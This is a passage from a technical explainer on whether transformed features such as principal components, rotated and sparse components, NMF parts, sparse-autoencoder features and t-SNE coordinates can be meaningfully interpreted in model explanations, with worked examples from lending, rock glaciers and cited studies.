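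*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) applies SHAP to a pipeline that begins with an anonymising encoder. This neural network turns each person's record into a few numbers before the data leave the organisation, and the prediction model receives only these numbers. But the organisation has the raw records and gets the predictions back, so it can compute SHAP values for the original variables. In an example with loan data, the average predicted probability of default is 11.9% and one applicant's is 18.5%. The reasons listed for the difference include heavy use of a credit limit and low scores from external sources, although the largest contribution comes from all the unlisted variables combined.

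Samuelson is an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies. *Integrated Quantum unveils quantum-resilient AI data layer* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the company has launched this system as a product called VEIL, so Samuelson has a commercial interest in showing that anonymised models remain explainable. His privacy claims need outside scrutiny, but the explanation method is sound for anyone who can run both the encoder and the model.

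### Costs of going back

The original variables are correlated, so when SHAP combines one applicant's income with another's debt, the variance of component 2 is five times what it is among real applicants. For example, an applicant with income one standard deviation above average and debt one standard deviation below is more than three standard deviations from the average on component 2. Few such cases appear in the training data, so a nonlinear model's output for them may be arbitrary, but SHAP still uses it to compute the attributions.

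Rankings of the original variables can also be less consistent across models than rankings of components. In *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023) trained five types of model to predict a person's sex from nine heart measurements of 2,000 people. All five were about 84% accurate, and SHAP ranked the mass of the left ventricle first in each. But the volume of the full left ventricle ranked third in one model and last in another. When they replaced the nine measurements with four components, the ranking was the same (1, 4, 2, 3) in four of the models, and in the fifth only the last two were reversed.

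Some of the agreement arises because four items have fewer possible orders than nine. Salih and colleagues used the components to check another method and did not translate this ranking back to the original variables. A cardiologist would probably still prefer the less consistent ranking, because "component 4" does not correspond to anything they could examine in the heart.

### What the translation needs

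Translating an explanation back to the original variables requires the loadings, or at least a way to run the step that produces the components. Outsiders have neither for the card-fraud data. Samuelson similarly defends his system by arguing that someone who copies the prediction model learns how the anonymous numbers lead to predictions, but not what the numbers mean. An honest auditor who receives only that model cannot learn what they mean either.

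The loadings are enough to calculate β, but an attribution also requires the applicant's values for the original variables and the averages of those variables. SHAP usually needs a sample of original records as well, to fill in the variables it treats as unknown.

Finally, the reader has to understand the original variables. Zytek and colleagues showed 94 people explanations of predictions about house prices and students, using either the model's transformed inputs or more familiar ones. Among participants with little experience of data or real estate, the average usefulness rating was 3.06 out of 5 with the familiar inputs and 2.40 with the transformed ones. One of them asked about the transformed version, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Participants who knew more about data but did not work in real estate preferred the transformed version, by 3.01 to 2.73. The study did not include principal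 components, which would presumably have been harder to understand than a standardised number of bedrooms.

In *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026), SHAP ranks component 36 first in all four models that estimate slum density. The researchers could use its loadings to translate it back to the original variables, but even a perfect translation would not help, because those variables have no names either. They are numbers that a neural network computed from satellite data.

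## When are components easier to understand than the original variables?

Translating an explanation back to the original variables helps only if people can make sense of those variables one at a time. Brenning (2021) argues in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* that people often can't do this when the variables are strongly correlated. If a variable never changes alone, an explanation of its separate effect is misleading, and a component that combines the correlated variables may be easier to understand.

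### Stripes on rock glaciers

Brenning's example is a model that detects rock glaciers, which are slow-moving masses of icy mountain permafrost with no visible ice. Their furrows and ridges look like stripes in satellite images. The data cover 1,000 locations in the Andes of central Chile, half with these structures and half without.

Six of the 46 features, such as the slope angle, describe the terrain. The other 40 measure texture with image filters that respond to stripes. These 40 cover every combination of five filter widths (from 5 to 50 metres), two filter shapes and four ways of summarising the responses to stripes in different directions (minimum, median, maximum and range).

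A texture feature has a name, such as "median response of the 10-metre filter", but few people could say what a one-unit increase looks like on the ground. It also makes little sense to imagine one feature changing alone, because the typical texture feature has a correlation of 0.92 with its closest counterpart, and even the most independent one has a correlation of 0.80.

Brenning trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on one part of the study area and tested it on another. It was 80.1% accurate with all the features and 75.9% accurate without the texture features, so texture as a group added about four percentage points. But when he shuffled the values of any single texture feature among the locations, accuracy fell little, because the other 39 features still contained much the same information. Someone who read only the resulting importance ranking could easily conclude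 that texture hardly matters.

Brenning then ran PCA on the 40 texture features. The first two components explain 72.2% of their variance. Component 1 is roughly the average of all 40 features, and experts could read it as the overall stripiness of the ground. High values of component 2 indicate a disorderly pattern without distinct, repeated stripes. The model predicts that a rock glacier is more likely where the ground is stripier and less likely where component 2 is high. Both components ranked high in importance. Two curves therefore replace 40, and Brenning remarks that it would be unreasonable to show a conference audience separate curves for all 46 features.

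### Inspecting a trained model along component axes

The random forest never received these components as inputs. Brenning trained it on the original features and used the components only to inspect it. If f is the trained model and T is the transformation that turns the original variables x into components w, then

g(w) = f(T⁻¹(w))

gives the model's prediction for any set of component values. One chooses the values, converts them back to original variables with the inverse transformation T⁻¹ and runs the model on the result. For the lender's two variables, raising component 1 by one unit means raising standardised income and standardised debt by 0.71 each and then computing the score as usual. To draw a curve for component 1, one can set it to the same value for every case, average the predictions and repeat this for other values.

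This method keeps all the components, even if the reader sees curves for only two, because the inverse transformation requires them all. This avoids the distorted coefficients that appear when a lender discards component 2.

Brenning also trained a random forest directly on the components, and its accuracy was 79.1%. The difference from 80.1% is ten locations in 1,000 and could be due to chance. But he reports that components have reduced accuracy more in other projects, and he doesn't want to risk a worse model to make it easier to explain. Also, the person who has to explain a model often can't retrain it.

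He also argues that moving along components avoids asking the model about unrealistic cases, but this is only partly true. Components are always uncorrelated, but the value of one can still limit the values another can take, unless the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, which real data seldom do exactly. For example, ground with almost no texture can't have a strong contrast between different kinds of texture, so a very low value of component 1 rules out extreme values of component 2. A curve that combines the two freely will still include some ground that can't exist.

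### Why he kept terrain and texture apart

Brenning ran PCA on the texture features alone and left the terrain features as they were, because the two groups measure different things and no correlation between a terrain feature and a texture feature exceeds 0.32. Slope angle, which turned out to be the most important feature overall, therefore remained a separate variable. PCA on all 46 features would have mixed slope angles and stripes in the same components.

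He also describes a way to keep the name of one variable within a correlated group. For standardised variables, one replaces every other variable xᵢ by

wᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢxₛ

where xₛ is the variable of interest and bᵢ is its correlation with xᵢ. If one now changes xₛ and holds the w's constant, the other variables move along with it as they usually do.

In the lender's risk formula, the effect of income depends on whether debt changes with it. Risk is −0.71 × income + 2.12 × debt, where both variables are standardised and their correlation is 0.8. When income is higher by 1, debt is higher by 0.8 on average, so the risk score changes by −0.71 + 0.8 × 2.12 = +0.99. Applicants with higher incomes therefore tend to have higher predicted risk. But for an applicant who expects a raise and whose debt will stay the same, the relevant number is −0.71.

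Correlation alone therefore doesn't make components the better choice. Income and debt are strongly correlated, but people can pay off a debt without changing their income, and they want to know what would happen if they did. They have no similar question about the median response of the 10-metre filter.

The nine heart measurements used by Salih and colleagues are a harder case. Some are arithmetically related, since the volume a ventricle pumps out is the difference between its full and emptied volumes, but cardiologists are familiar with each one. SHAP ranked the measurements differently in each of five models, but when components replaced them, it ranked the components almost identically across models. Salih and colleagues also propose a method that keeps the original measurements. They remove the top-ranked measurement, retrain the model, rank the rest again and repeat, then combine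 each measurement's positions into one score. The resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.61 with an order based on published differences between the sexes, compared with 0.38 for the original SHAP ranking. With only nine measurements, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that components are not the only way to deal with correlated variables.

### Rotating components towards simple loadings

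Brenning's texture components happened to be readable, but methods such as rotation can make readable components more likely. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* explains that, once the components to keep have been chosen, infinitely many sets of axes account for the data equally well. PCA picks the set that puts the most variance into the first few components, which usually gives nearly every variable a nonzero loading.

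*Varimax*, the best-known rotation method, picks the set in which the squared loadings vary the most, so that each is either large or close to zero. Suppose a lender has four standardised variables, with correlations of 0.8 between income and savings, 0.8 between debt and monthly repayments, and 0.4 between all other pairs. The first two components before and after rotation are these:

| Variable | Component 1 | Component 2 | Rotated component A | Rotated component B |
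|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Debt | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Monthly repayments | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |

Before rotation, all the squared loadings are 0.25, so they don't vary. Afterwards, half are 0.5 and half are zero. A reader could then call component A "means" and component B "obligations". The rotated and unrotated pairs each hold 90% of the variance, and a linear model that uses both components will make the same predictions from either pair.

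*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) reports that Earth scientists, among others, use varimax and that experts recognise the rotated components as important factors in their field.

Rotation removes two properties of principal components. Each component now has a variance of 1.8, instead of 2.6 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the first no longer accounts for more of the variance. The components are also correlated again, at 0.44. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006) point out in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis* that only ordinary principal components have both perpendicular directions and uncorrelated values. Applicants who differ in means but not in obligations are still easier to find than applicants who differ in income but not in savings.

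The result also depends on how many components one keeps. Adding a third component can change the first two after rotation, which never happens in ordinary PCA. If the lender kept all four components, varimax would return the four original variables.

### Sparse loadings

In real data, rotation rarely makes a loading exactly zero. People tend to ignore the small loadings, which can hide the variables that matter. Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021) note in *A Guide for Sparse PCA* that leading statistics packages such as SPSS even leave small loadings out of their printed tables.

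Zou and colleagues use ten artificial variables to show how keeping only the largest loadings can mislead. Four variables are noisy copies of one hidden factor, and four are noisy copies of a second, independent factor. The last two are noisy copies of a third factor, which is mostly a mixture of the first two and is closer to the second. In the first principal component, the last two variables have loadings of −0.401 and the four copies of the second factor have loadings of −0.395. Keeping the four largest loadings in absolute value therefore selects the last two variables but only two of the four copies of the second factor.

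*Sparse PCA* builds the zeros into the calculation. Ordinary PCA can be written as a search for the components that best reconstruct the original variables. Zou and colleagues add a penalty, and in its simplest form their method minimises

Σ ‖x − ABᵀx‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in B)

where x is one case, Bᵀx computes its components and A reconstructs the variables from them. A loading now stays in the component only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs, and a larger λ produces more zeros. The columns of A have a fixed length, since otherwise one could escape the penalty by shrinking B and enlarging A. In the artificial example, when told to use four variables per component, the method finds the right four both times.

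One classic real dataset contains 13 measurements for each of 180 timber props. Six ordinary principal components explain 86.9% of the variance, and all 78 of their loadings are nonzero. Six sparse components explain 75.8% with only 18 nonzero loadings. The first sparse component loads most heavily on the diameter and length of the prop, so it roughly measures size. The second consists almost entirely of moisture and density. Each of the last three contains only one measurement, such as the number of knots, so it is equivalent to an original variable.

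The main drawback is the lost variance, here 11 percentage points. Sparse components can also be correlated, in which case their variances overlap and no longer add up to the total. *Orthogonal Simple Component Analysis* (2011) notes that methods other than rotation generally don't keep the axes at right angles either, which makes it harder to plot several components together.

A component can also be sparse without being readable. In a cancer dataset with 16,063 genes, Zou and colleagues rebuilt the first component from 2.5% of the genes, or about 400, and its share of the variance fell only from 46% to 40%. A biologist may find 400 genes a useful shortlist for further study but can't take them in at a glance.

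### Whole faces and parts of faces

*Non-negative matrix factorisation*, or NMF, makes components more readable by forbidding minus signs. It approximates a table of data V by a product,

V ≈ WH

in which each column of W is a component and each column of H lists how much of every component one case contains. No entry of W or H may be negative.

The best-known demonstration, from 1999, compared PCA with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) on small portraits. PCA represents each portrait by adding some images of whole faces and subtracting others. A nose may appear in the result only because several of these images cancel out everywhere else, so most of the components mean little on their own. NMF only adds components, so none can remove brightness that another has added. This favours small pieces that fit many different portraits. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with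 Sparseness Constraints*, repeated the experiment on the same images and again got components that look like mouths, noses and eyes.

But non-negativity alone doesn't guarantee parts. When Hoyer used another collection of portraits, in which the faces were less well aligned, NMF produced whole faces. He therefore let the user set how sparse the components should be, on the scale

sparseness = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

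where n is the number of entries. A component with equal weights on everything scores 0 and one with a single nonzero entry scores 1. In the table above, the loadings of component 1 score 0 and those of "means" score 0.59. With the sparseness set to 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75, the poorly aligned portraits also broke up into parts.

The setting can also turn parts back into whole faces, as a sparseness of 0.2 did on the well-aligned portraits. The researcher's choice of setting therefore partly determines the parts, and the right choice depends on the subject. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor looking for diseases in a table of symptoms. Most diseases are rare, so each patient should have few of them, but one disease can cause many symptoms. Forcing each disease to have few symptoms would make the components tidier but less accurate.

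NMF has other limitations. It can't use standardised variables, because these are negative for everyone below average. With the same number of components, it can't reconstruct the data better than uncentred PCA, which gives the best possible fit. The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, so different random starting values may lead to different components.

### Sparse codes for a network's internal activity

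*Sparse autoencoders* apply the same idea inside neural networks. When a network processes a word or an image patch, each layer produces a long list of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the procedure for image models. A second, small network converts the list into another list in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs the original list from it. Researchers look at the inputs for which an entry is largest and give that entry a label such as "stripes". Several groups have found entries in both language and image models that seem very easy to interpret.

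Recent tests cast doubt on what these labels show. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data with known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Using the activity of real networks, the researchers also compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had part of their values fixed at random. The fully trained ones scored 0.90 for interpretability and the partly random ones 0.87.

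Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network under study instead. In many settings, the labels from autoencoders trained on language models with random weights scored about as well as the labels from autoencoders trained on real language models. Text and images have their own structure, so a label may correctly describe the inputs that activate an entry without describing anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but recommend that researchers always run the same comparison with a random network.

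### Does a component deserve its name?

People are good at finding a meaning for any list of loadings. If a component combined income, age and the number of phone calls to the bank, somebody would call it "maturity", and if the signs were reversed, they could probably defend a different name just as well. Brenning reports that experts could interpret his components, but he doesn't describe a test of their interpretations, although there are several ways to run one.

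To check whether a component is stable across samples, one can draw many new samples from the data, recompute the components each time and see whether the same variables have large loadings. Sparse components need this check too. *An Interpretable and Stable Framework for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) warns that loadings can be very sensitive to the sample when there are many variables and few cases.

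Guerra-Urzola and colleagues quote a formula that shows how serious this can be for ordinary PCA. In a simple model with one real component plus noise, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one approaches

(ω² − c) / (ω² + cω)

for large samples, or zero if ω² is smaller than c. Here ω is the ratio of signal to noise and c is the number of variables per case. With ω = 2 and ten cases per variable, the estimate is off by roughly 15 degrees. With two variables per case it is off by 60 degrees, and a name based on its loadings would describe mostly noise. Brenning's 1,000 locations and 40 texture features are on the safe side of this, although neighbouring locations may resemble each other and so count for less than 1,000 independent cases.

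Even a stable component is hard to understand if its large loadings fall on unrelated variables. A fair test of this requires variables that someone grouped beforehand. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues used 500 people's answers to a personality questionnaire whose designers had written 48 questions for each of five traits, 240 in all. Five ordinary components explained 24% of the variance, and every question contributed to each one. A sparse method explained 18% and used 64 questions per component. In one sparse component, 34 of the 64 questions were about neuroticism and 17 about extraversion. Two others consisted mainly of questions about conscientiousness and openness, but another mixed extraversion with agreeableness.

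Another sparse method explained more of the variance, 22%, but used only three of the 48 questions about neuroticism across all five components. Choosing a method by explained variance alone would therefore have meant choosing one that almost left out neuroticism. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues attribute such differences to what each method makes sparse. Some methods limit the number of variables used to compute a component, which suits a compact summary. Others limit the number of variables that the component helps to reconstruct, which the researchers found better for discovering structure.

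The most direct test is to give experts the name without the loadings and ask them to predict how cases score on the component. For stripiness, one could show a geologist 20 pairs of satellite images that played no part in choosing the name and ask which image in each pair has the higher value of component 1. A geologist who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The test would be worth repeating with a component whose loadings had been shuffled among the variables and that other experts had then named. If experts did as well with that name, the original loadings would account for little of their success in the first test.

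Automated scoring of autoencoder labels is often similar, with a language model using the label to predict where an entry will be active. The results of Heap and colleagues therefore apply here too. A name can pass this test even if the model under study doesn't use the component, so one also has to change the component's value and see whether the predictions change. Brenning did this for the rock glaciers by shuffling the values of the texture components and measuring how much accuracy the random forest lost.

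## Why do the axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning as features?

Even if people disagree about whether a principal component's name fits, they can use its loadings to write it as a weighted sum of the original variables, which is impossible for a t-SNE coordinate. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, draws data with many variables as a flat plot. It gives each case two numbers that mark its position in the plot. A developer can pass those numbers to a decision tree or a linear model like any other features without causing an error.

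### How t-SNE places the points

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure in formulas. The first step turns distances between cases into probabilities. The probability that case i would pick case j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two cases in the original variables and the sum runs over all cases k other than i. The numerator is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on case i, and σᵢ is its width. Suppose that case i has only three other cases around it, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With a width of 1, their probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. With a width of 2, they are 49%, 33% and 18%.

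The user controls the widths through a setting called the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each case should have. It is defined as 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities, so k equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of k. In the example, a width of 1 gives a perplexity of 1.7 and a width of 2 gives 2.8. The algorithm adjusts each case's width until the perplexity matches the user's number, which is often 30. Cases therefore get narrower curves in crowded regions than in sparse ones.

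Case i may give case j a different probability than j gives i, so the algorithm combines the two:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of cases. It then defines a similarity for each pair of points in the plot,

qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + rₖₗ²)⁻¹

where rᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points in the plot and the sum runs over all pairs. This curve comes from Student's t-distribution and has heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning that it falls more slowly at large distances. The reason is a lack of room. In a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from each other, whereas 50 variables allow 51 such points. If we leave out the normalising sums and use a width of 1, two cases at a distance of 1 in the data have the right similarity in the plot at a distance of 0.8, but two cases at a distance of 3 need a distance of 9.4. Moderately distant cases can thus drift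 far apart and leave space for the close neighbours.

The last step moves the points to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of numbers,

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

which is zero if every pair is as similar in the plot as in the data. It grows fastest when the plot separates close neighbours. The algorithm starts from some initial layout and shifts the points a little at a time, pulling neighbours together and pushing other pairs apart, until small shifts no longer help. Different starting layouts can lead to different plots.

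### A split that depends on how the plot is turned

These formulas depend on the points' positions only through rᵢⱼ, the distances between points in the plot. Rotating, flipping or shifting the whole plot changes neither those distances nor the divergence. Every t-SNE plot therefore has infinitely many rotated and mirrored versions that fit the data equally well. For this reason, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, recommends leaving out axis labels such as "t-SNE 1".

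Suppose a lender makes a t-SNE plot of its applicants and trains a tree on the coordinates. The tree has a single split, which approves an applicant if coordinate 1 is greater than 3. Now turn the plot by 45 degrees. The old coordinate 1 equals the sum of the two new coordinates divided by √2, so the same rule becomes

new coordinate 1 + new coordinate 2 > 4.24

A condition on one feature has become a condition on both. Four applicants show what this does to a tree:

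| Applicant | Decision | Original coordinates | After the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 4, −3 | 4.95, 0.71 |
| B | Approve | 4, 5 | −0.71, 6.36 |
| C | Refuse | 2, −3 | 3.54, −0.71 |
| D | Refuse | 2, 5 | −2.12, 4.95 |

One split separates the approvals from the refusals in the original plot, but no single split on either coordinate does so in the turned plot. A tree now needs two splits for these four applicants, and with hundreds of applicants on either side it would need many splits to approximate the slanted boundary. The tree's size, its thresholds and some of its predictions for other applicants would depend on the angle of rotation, which has nothing to do with lending.

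A linear model can give the same scores after the rotation, but its explanation changes. If the score is 2 × coordinate 1, applicant A scores 2 points above the average of the four applicants, and the attributions are +2 for coordinate 1 and 0 for coordinate 2. After the rotation, the model that gives the same scores is 1.41 × new coordinate 1 + 1.41 × new coordinate 2, and applicant A's attributions are +5 and −3. Both pairs of attributions are correct Shapley values for the same prediction.

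Principal components have arbitrary signs and can rotate when two variances are nearly equal, but otherwise the data determine their directions. In t-SNE, every rotation of the plot fits the data equally well. A developer can choose an orientation by convention, for example by rotating the finished plot so that it is widest from left to right, or by using the first two principal components as the starting layout. This makes the orientation more repeatable, but coordinate 1 still isn't a measurement, because moving to the right corresponds to different changes in the data in different parts of the plot.

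### One more unit to the right

t-SNE has no common scale because each case has its own width σᵢ. If all the distances around a case double, the algorithm doubles the width and arrives at the same probabilities. Suppose two groups of applicants are far apart and have the same structure, but one varies twice as much in income, debt and every other feature. They would appear about equally large in the plot, so one unit would represent twice as much difference in one group as in the other. Biologists developed a variant, den-SNE, to keep such differences in density visible.

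Distances between groups are even harder to interpret. With a width of 1, the Gaussian is practically zero at distances of both 10 and 100, so the probabilities contain almost no information about which of two distant groups is farther away. De Bodt and colleagues warn that the gaps between clusters don't indicate distances in the original data, and advise removing the axis tick marks.

A t-SNE plot may not place an intermediate case between the groups it comes from. When de Bodt and colleagues plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations, t-SNE and the similar method UMAP formed clusters of people with recent shared ancestry. They caution that a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between the two. In the PCA plot of the same data, people from Central and South America, many of whom have both European and African ancestors, appeared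 between the groups. A t-SNE coordinate used as a measure of ancestry could therefore give such a child the same value as people with ancestors from only one continent.

Changing one coordinate alone also makes little sense. If applicant A's coordinate 1 rises by 5 while coordinate 2 stays the same, the point may land in another cluster or in an empty gap. t-SNE has no inverse that would map the new position back to an income and a debt. Computing Shapley values by combining one applicant's coordinate 1 with another applicant's coordinate 2 involves many such positions.

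### No formula for a new case

With PCA, a developer can compute a new applicant's components from the stored loadings. t-SNE gives only positions for the cases it was run on. It has no *out-of-sample mapping*, a rule that places a new case in an existing plot without recomputing the whole plot.

A lender could run t-SNE again with the new applicant included, but the other applicants' positions would change, and "coordinate 1 greater than 3" would refer to a plot that no longer exists. The lender could instead keep the old positions fixed and let the algorithm move only the new point. This gives the new applicant coordinates, but calculating them requires the earlier applicants' records, and the result still depends on where t-SNE had placed those applicants.

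Bergam and colleagues show how strongly one case can affect where t-SNE places the others. They drew 400 points from two groups in a space of 2,000 variables, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared, although a PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. If every variable has a variance of 1, a typical point is about 45 units from the centre but about 63 from other members of its own group. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE favours layouts that place it close to all of them. An ordinary feature, such as a loan applicant's income, doesn't change when somebody else applies.

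Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, tested how well such coordinates work as features. They used Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten classes, and reduced the 784 pixels to two coordinates. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image to the class of the images closest to it, then made the following errors:

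| Features | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| t-SNE | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| UMAP | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| UMAP trained with the class labels | 1.8% | 16.2% |
| PCA | 30.5% | 51.7% |

A classifier using two t-SNE coordinates did almost as well on the training images as one using all the pixels, but it was wrong half the time on the test images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the missing mapping caused these errors.

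The figure is hard to interpret, however. PCA has a formula for placing new cases but did slightly worse than t-SNE on the test images, so a poor test score alone does not show that a method lacks such a formula. The gap between training and test error, 41 points for t-SNE and 21 for PCA, is better evidence. It is also unclear how the test images got their positions. For their artificial data, Zhang and colleagues describe fitting each method to the training cases and then using it to place the test cases, which ordinary t-SNE cannot do. If t-SNE had instead processed all the clothing images together, the test images should have landed near similar training images, and the error should have been not far above the 14.6% for raw pixels.

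The results look more like those of two separate runs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' artificial tests, the data form two well-separated groups and the classifier predicts a yes-or-no outcome related to the group. The average error over 100 such datasets rose from 16.4% in training to 51.0% in testing with t-SNE, but only from 17.0% to 30.4% with PCA. If the test cases were plotted separately, the two groups would land on the same sides as in the training plot about half the time and on swapped sides the other half. Errors of around 30% and 70% would then average 50%. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and Zhang and colleagues do not report it. If it is right, the 50.4% reflects arbitrary orientation as much as the missing formula, and a developer who trained a model on one t-SNE plot and applied it to another would run into both problems.

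### Different data, the same plot

A reader who sees two clusters far apart, with a tree's split running between them, will probably conclude that the two kinds of case are very different. Bergam and colleagues prove that the plot cannot support this conclusion. Their argument starts from a simple property of the first formula. If one adds the same constant C to every squared distance, each Gaussian term becomes

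exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The new factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities and the set of plots that t-SNE can produce stay the same.

Suppose that cases in the same group are 1 unit apart and cases in different groups are 3 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, which correspond to distances of 31.64 and 31.76. Cases in different groups were three times as far apart as cases in the same group, but now they are only 0.4% farther apart. Such data are easy to construct by giving each case an extra variable of its own, with a value of 22.4 for that case and zero for all the others.

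Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of a clustering with the *silhouette score*. For a single case it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group and b the average distance to the nearest other group. In the example the score falls from 0.67 to 0.004. They prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction, however small, there is another dataset with that fraction of the original score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots, whatever the perplexity. As a demonstration they took measurements of 2,638 blood cells, with 50 variables per cell, and constructed an "impostor" dataset with far weaker clusters. The two plots are practically indistinguishable.

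Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so each cell in the impostor still has the same nearest neighbour, the same second-nearest and so on. The plot doesn't show how much closer those neighbours are than the other cells.

Cancelling the constant C can be an advantage, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Independent noise in thousands of variables adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, much like C, so a method that cancels the constant can still find groups underneath the noise. Many users run PCA before t-SNE, and the cancellation is then no longer exact, but datasets of very different cluster strength still produced similar plots in Bergam and colleagues' experiments.

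Bergam and colleagues also prove a converse. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce for the same number of cases, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by as little as one likes. In their demonstration, changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% produced strikingly different plots. They chose these changes deliberately, and accidental changes would rarely be so well coordinated. But in data with very many variables, distances are often nearly equal, so small differences can shape the whole plot.

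Another of their theorems shows that no finished t-SNE plot can show a point as extremely isolated, however isolated it is in the data. In a large plot, the gap between one point and the rest can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, and in practice it seldom exceeds a fifth of that width. In one test, they used a sample of 5,050 transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, from the card-payment data with the unnamed components V1 to V28. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other payments, whereas t-SNE mixed them in. A fraud model that used only the two t-SNE coordinates would have lost much of the information that V12 and V14 still contained.

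### How scientists read the axes

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examines 71 articles from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contain dimensionality reduction plots. In 89% of the articles, the plots had drawn axes. In 34 articles, the text gave a meaning to whole regions of the plot, usually by interpreting the axes or the four quadrants.

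Most of the plots came from PCA, whose axes can legitimately be interpreted through the loadings, so these percentages don't measure how often scientists misread t-SNE. Cashman and colleagues did find articles with axes titled "TSNE1" and "TSNE2", and one case in which the quadrants of a plot defined four clusters. They also often found scientists interpreting the distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve them. They give no count for any of these mistakes, and their sample includes only articles that had more than five citations and whose full text they could easily get.

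Defining clusters by quadrants amounts to using a small decision tree that splits on "coordinate 1 greater than 0" and then on "coordinate 2 greater than 0". Turning the plot by 45 degrees would move cases from one cluster to another. Scientists presumably do this out of habit rather than carelessness. PCA and t-SNE plots both show coloured dots on two axes, so a person who has learned to read the axes of one will naturally try the same with the other. Cashman and colleagues suggest that scientists prefer PCA partly because they need to draw conclusions from distances and directions, which a linear method allows to some extent.

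### What the plots are good for

t-SNE is still useful for its original purpose. De Bodt and colleagues compare such plots to microscopes, which reveal things that people then have to investigate by other means. They have used them to find clusters of retracted articles among scientific abstracts and a common precursor of two types of cell. The plots can also reveal duplicated samples and wrong labels. Critics have compared reading them to reading tea leaves, but de Bodt and colleagues reply that clustering algorithms, which attract less criticism, also require subjective choices and arguably distort the data more.

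There is good evidence that t-SNE plots preserve neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues ran six methods on four datasets and counted how many of each case's ten nearest neighbours in the data were still among its ten nearest in the plot. t-SNE did best on this measure, while PCA and another method that tries to preserve all distances did best at keeping distances in proportion over the whole dataset. For one of the datasets, a language model had turned each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into a list of 768 numbers. t-SNE grouped the paragraphs into recognisable topics and subtopics, such as individual countries. The first two principal components contained less than 7% of the variance, and their plot showed no clear groups.

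Rotating a t-SNE plot can change a paragraph's first coordinate from 3.2 to some other value, but it doesn't change which paragraphs are close together. A person can therefore learn from the plot by looking at which cases surround a given case and asking what they have in common. The plot only suggests a hypothesis, though, because t-SNE can also separate cases that belong together. De Bodt and colleagues advise against using two-dimensional plots for regression, classification or clustering, since any distortion in the plot will affect the results. They recommend using more dimensions for those tasks and testing whatever the plot suggests by other means.

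### What parametric versions and UMAP repair

A *parametric* version of t-SNE supplies the missing formula by training a neural network that takes a case's original variables as input and outputs a position. Training adjusts the network's weights instead of moving the points directly, but it minimises the same divergence as standard t-SNE. The trained network can then quickly place a new applicant without moving the earlier ones.

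Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020) explain in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* why this is awkward for t-SNE. The denominator of qᵢⱼ runs over all pairs of points, so in principle every training step needs the positions of the entire dataset. The original parametric t-SNE avoided this by dividing the data into large batches, of 5,000 cases for example, and treating each as a separate dataset. As a result, training doesn't explicitly preserve the relationships between cases in different batches.

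UMAP avoids the denominator. It uses the formulas

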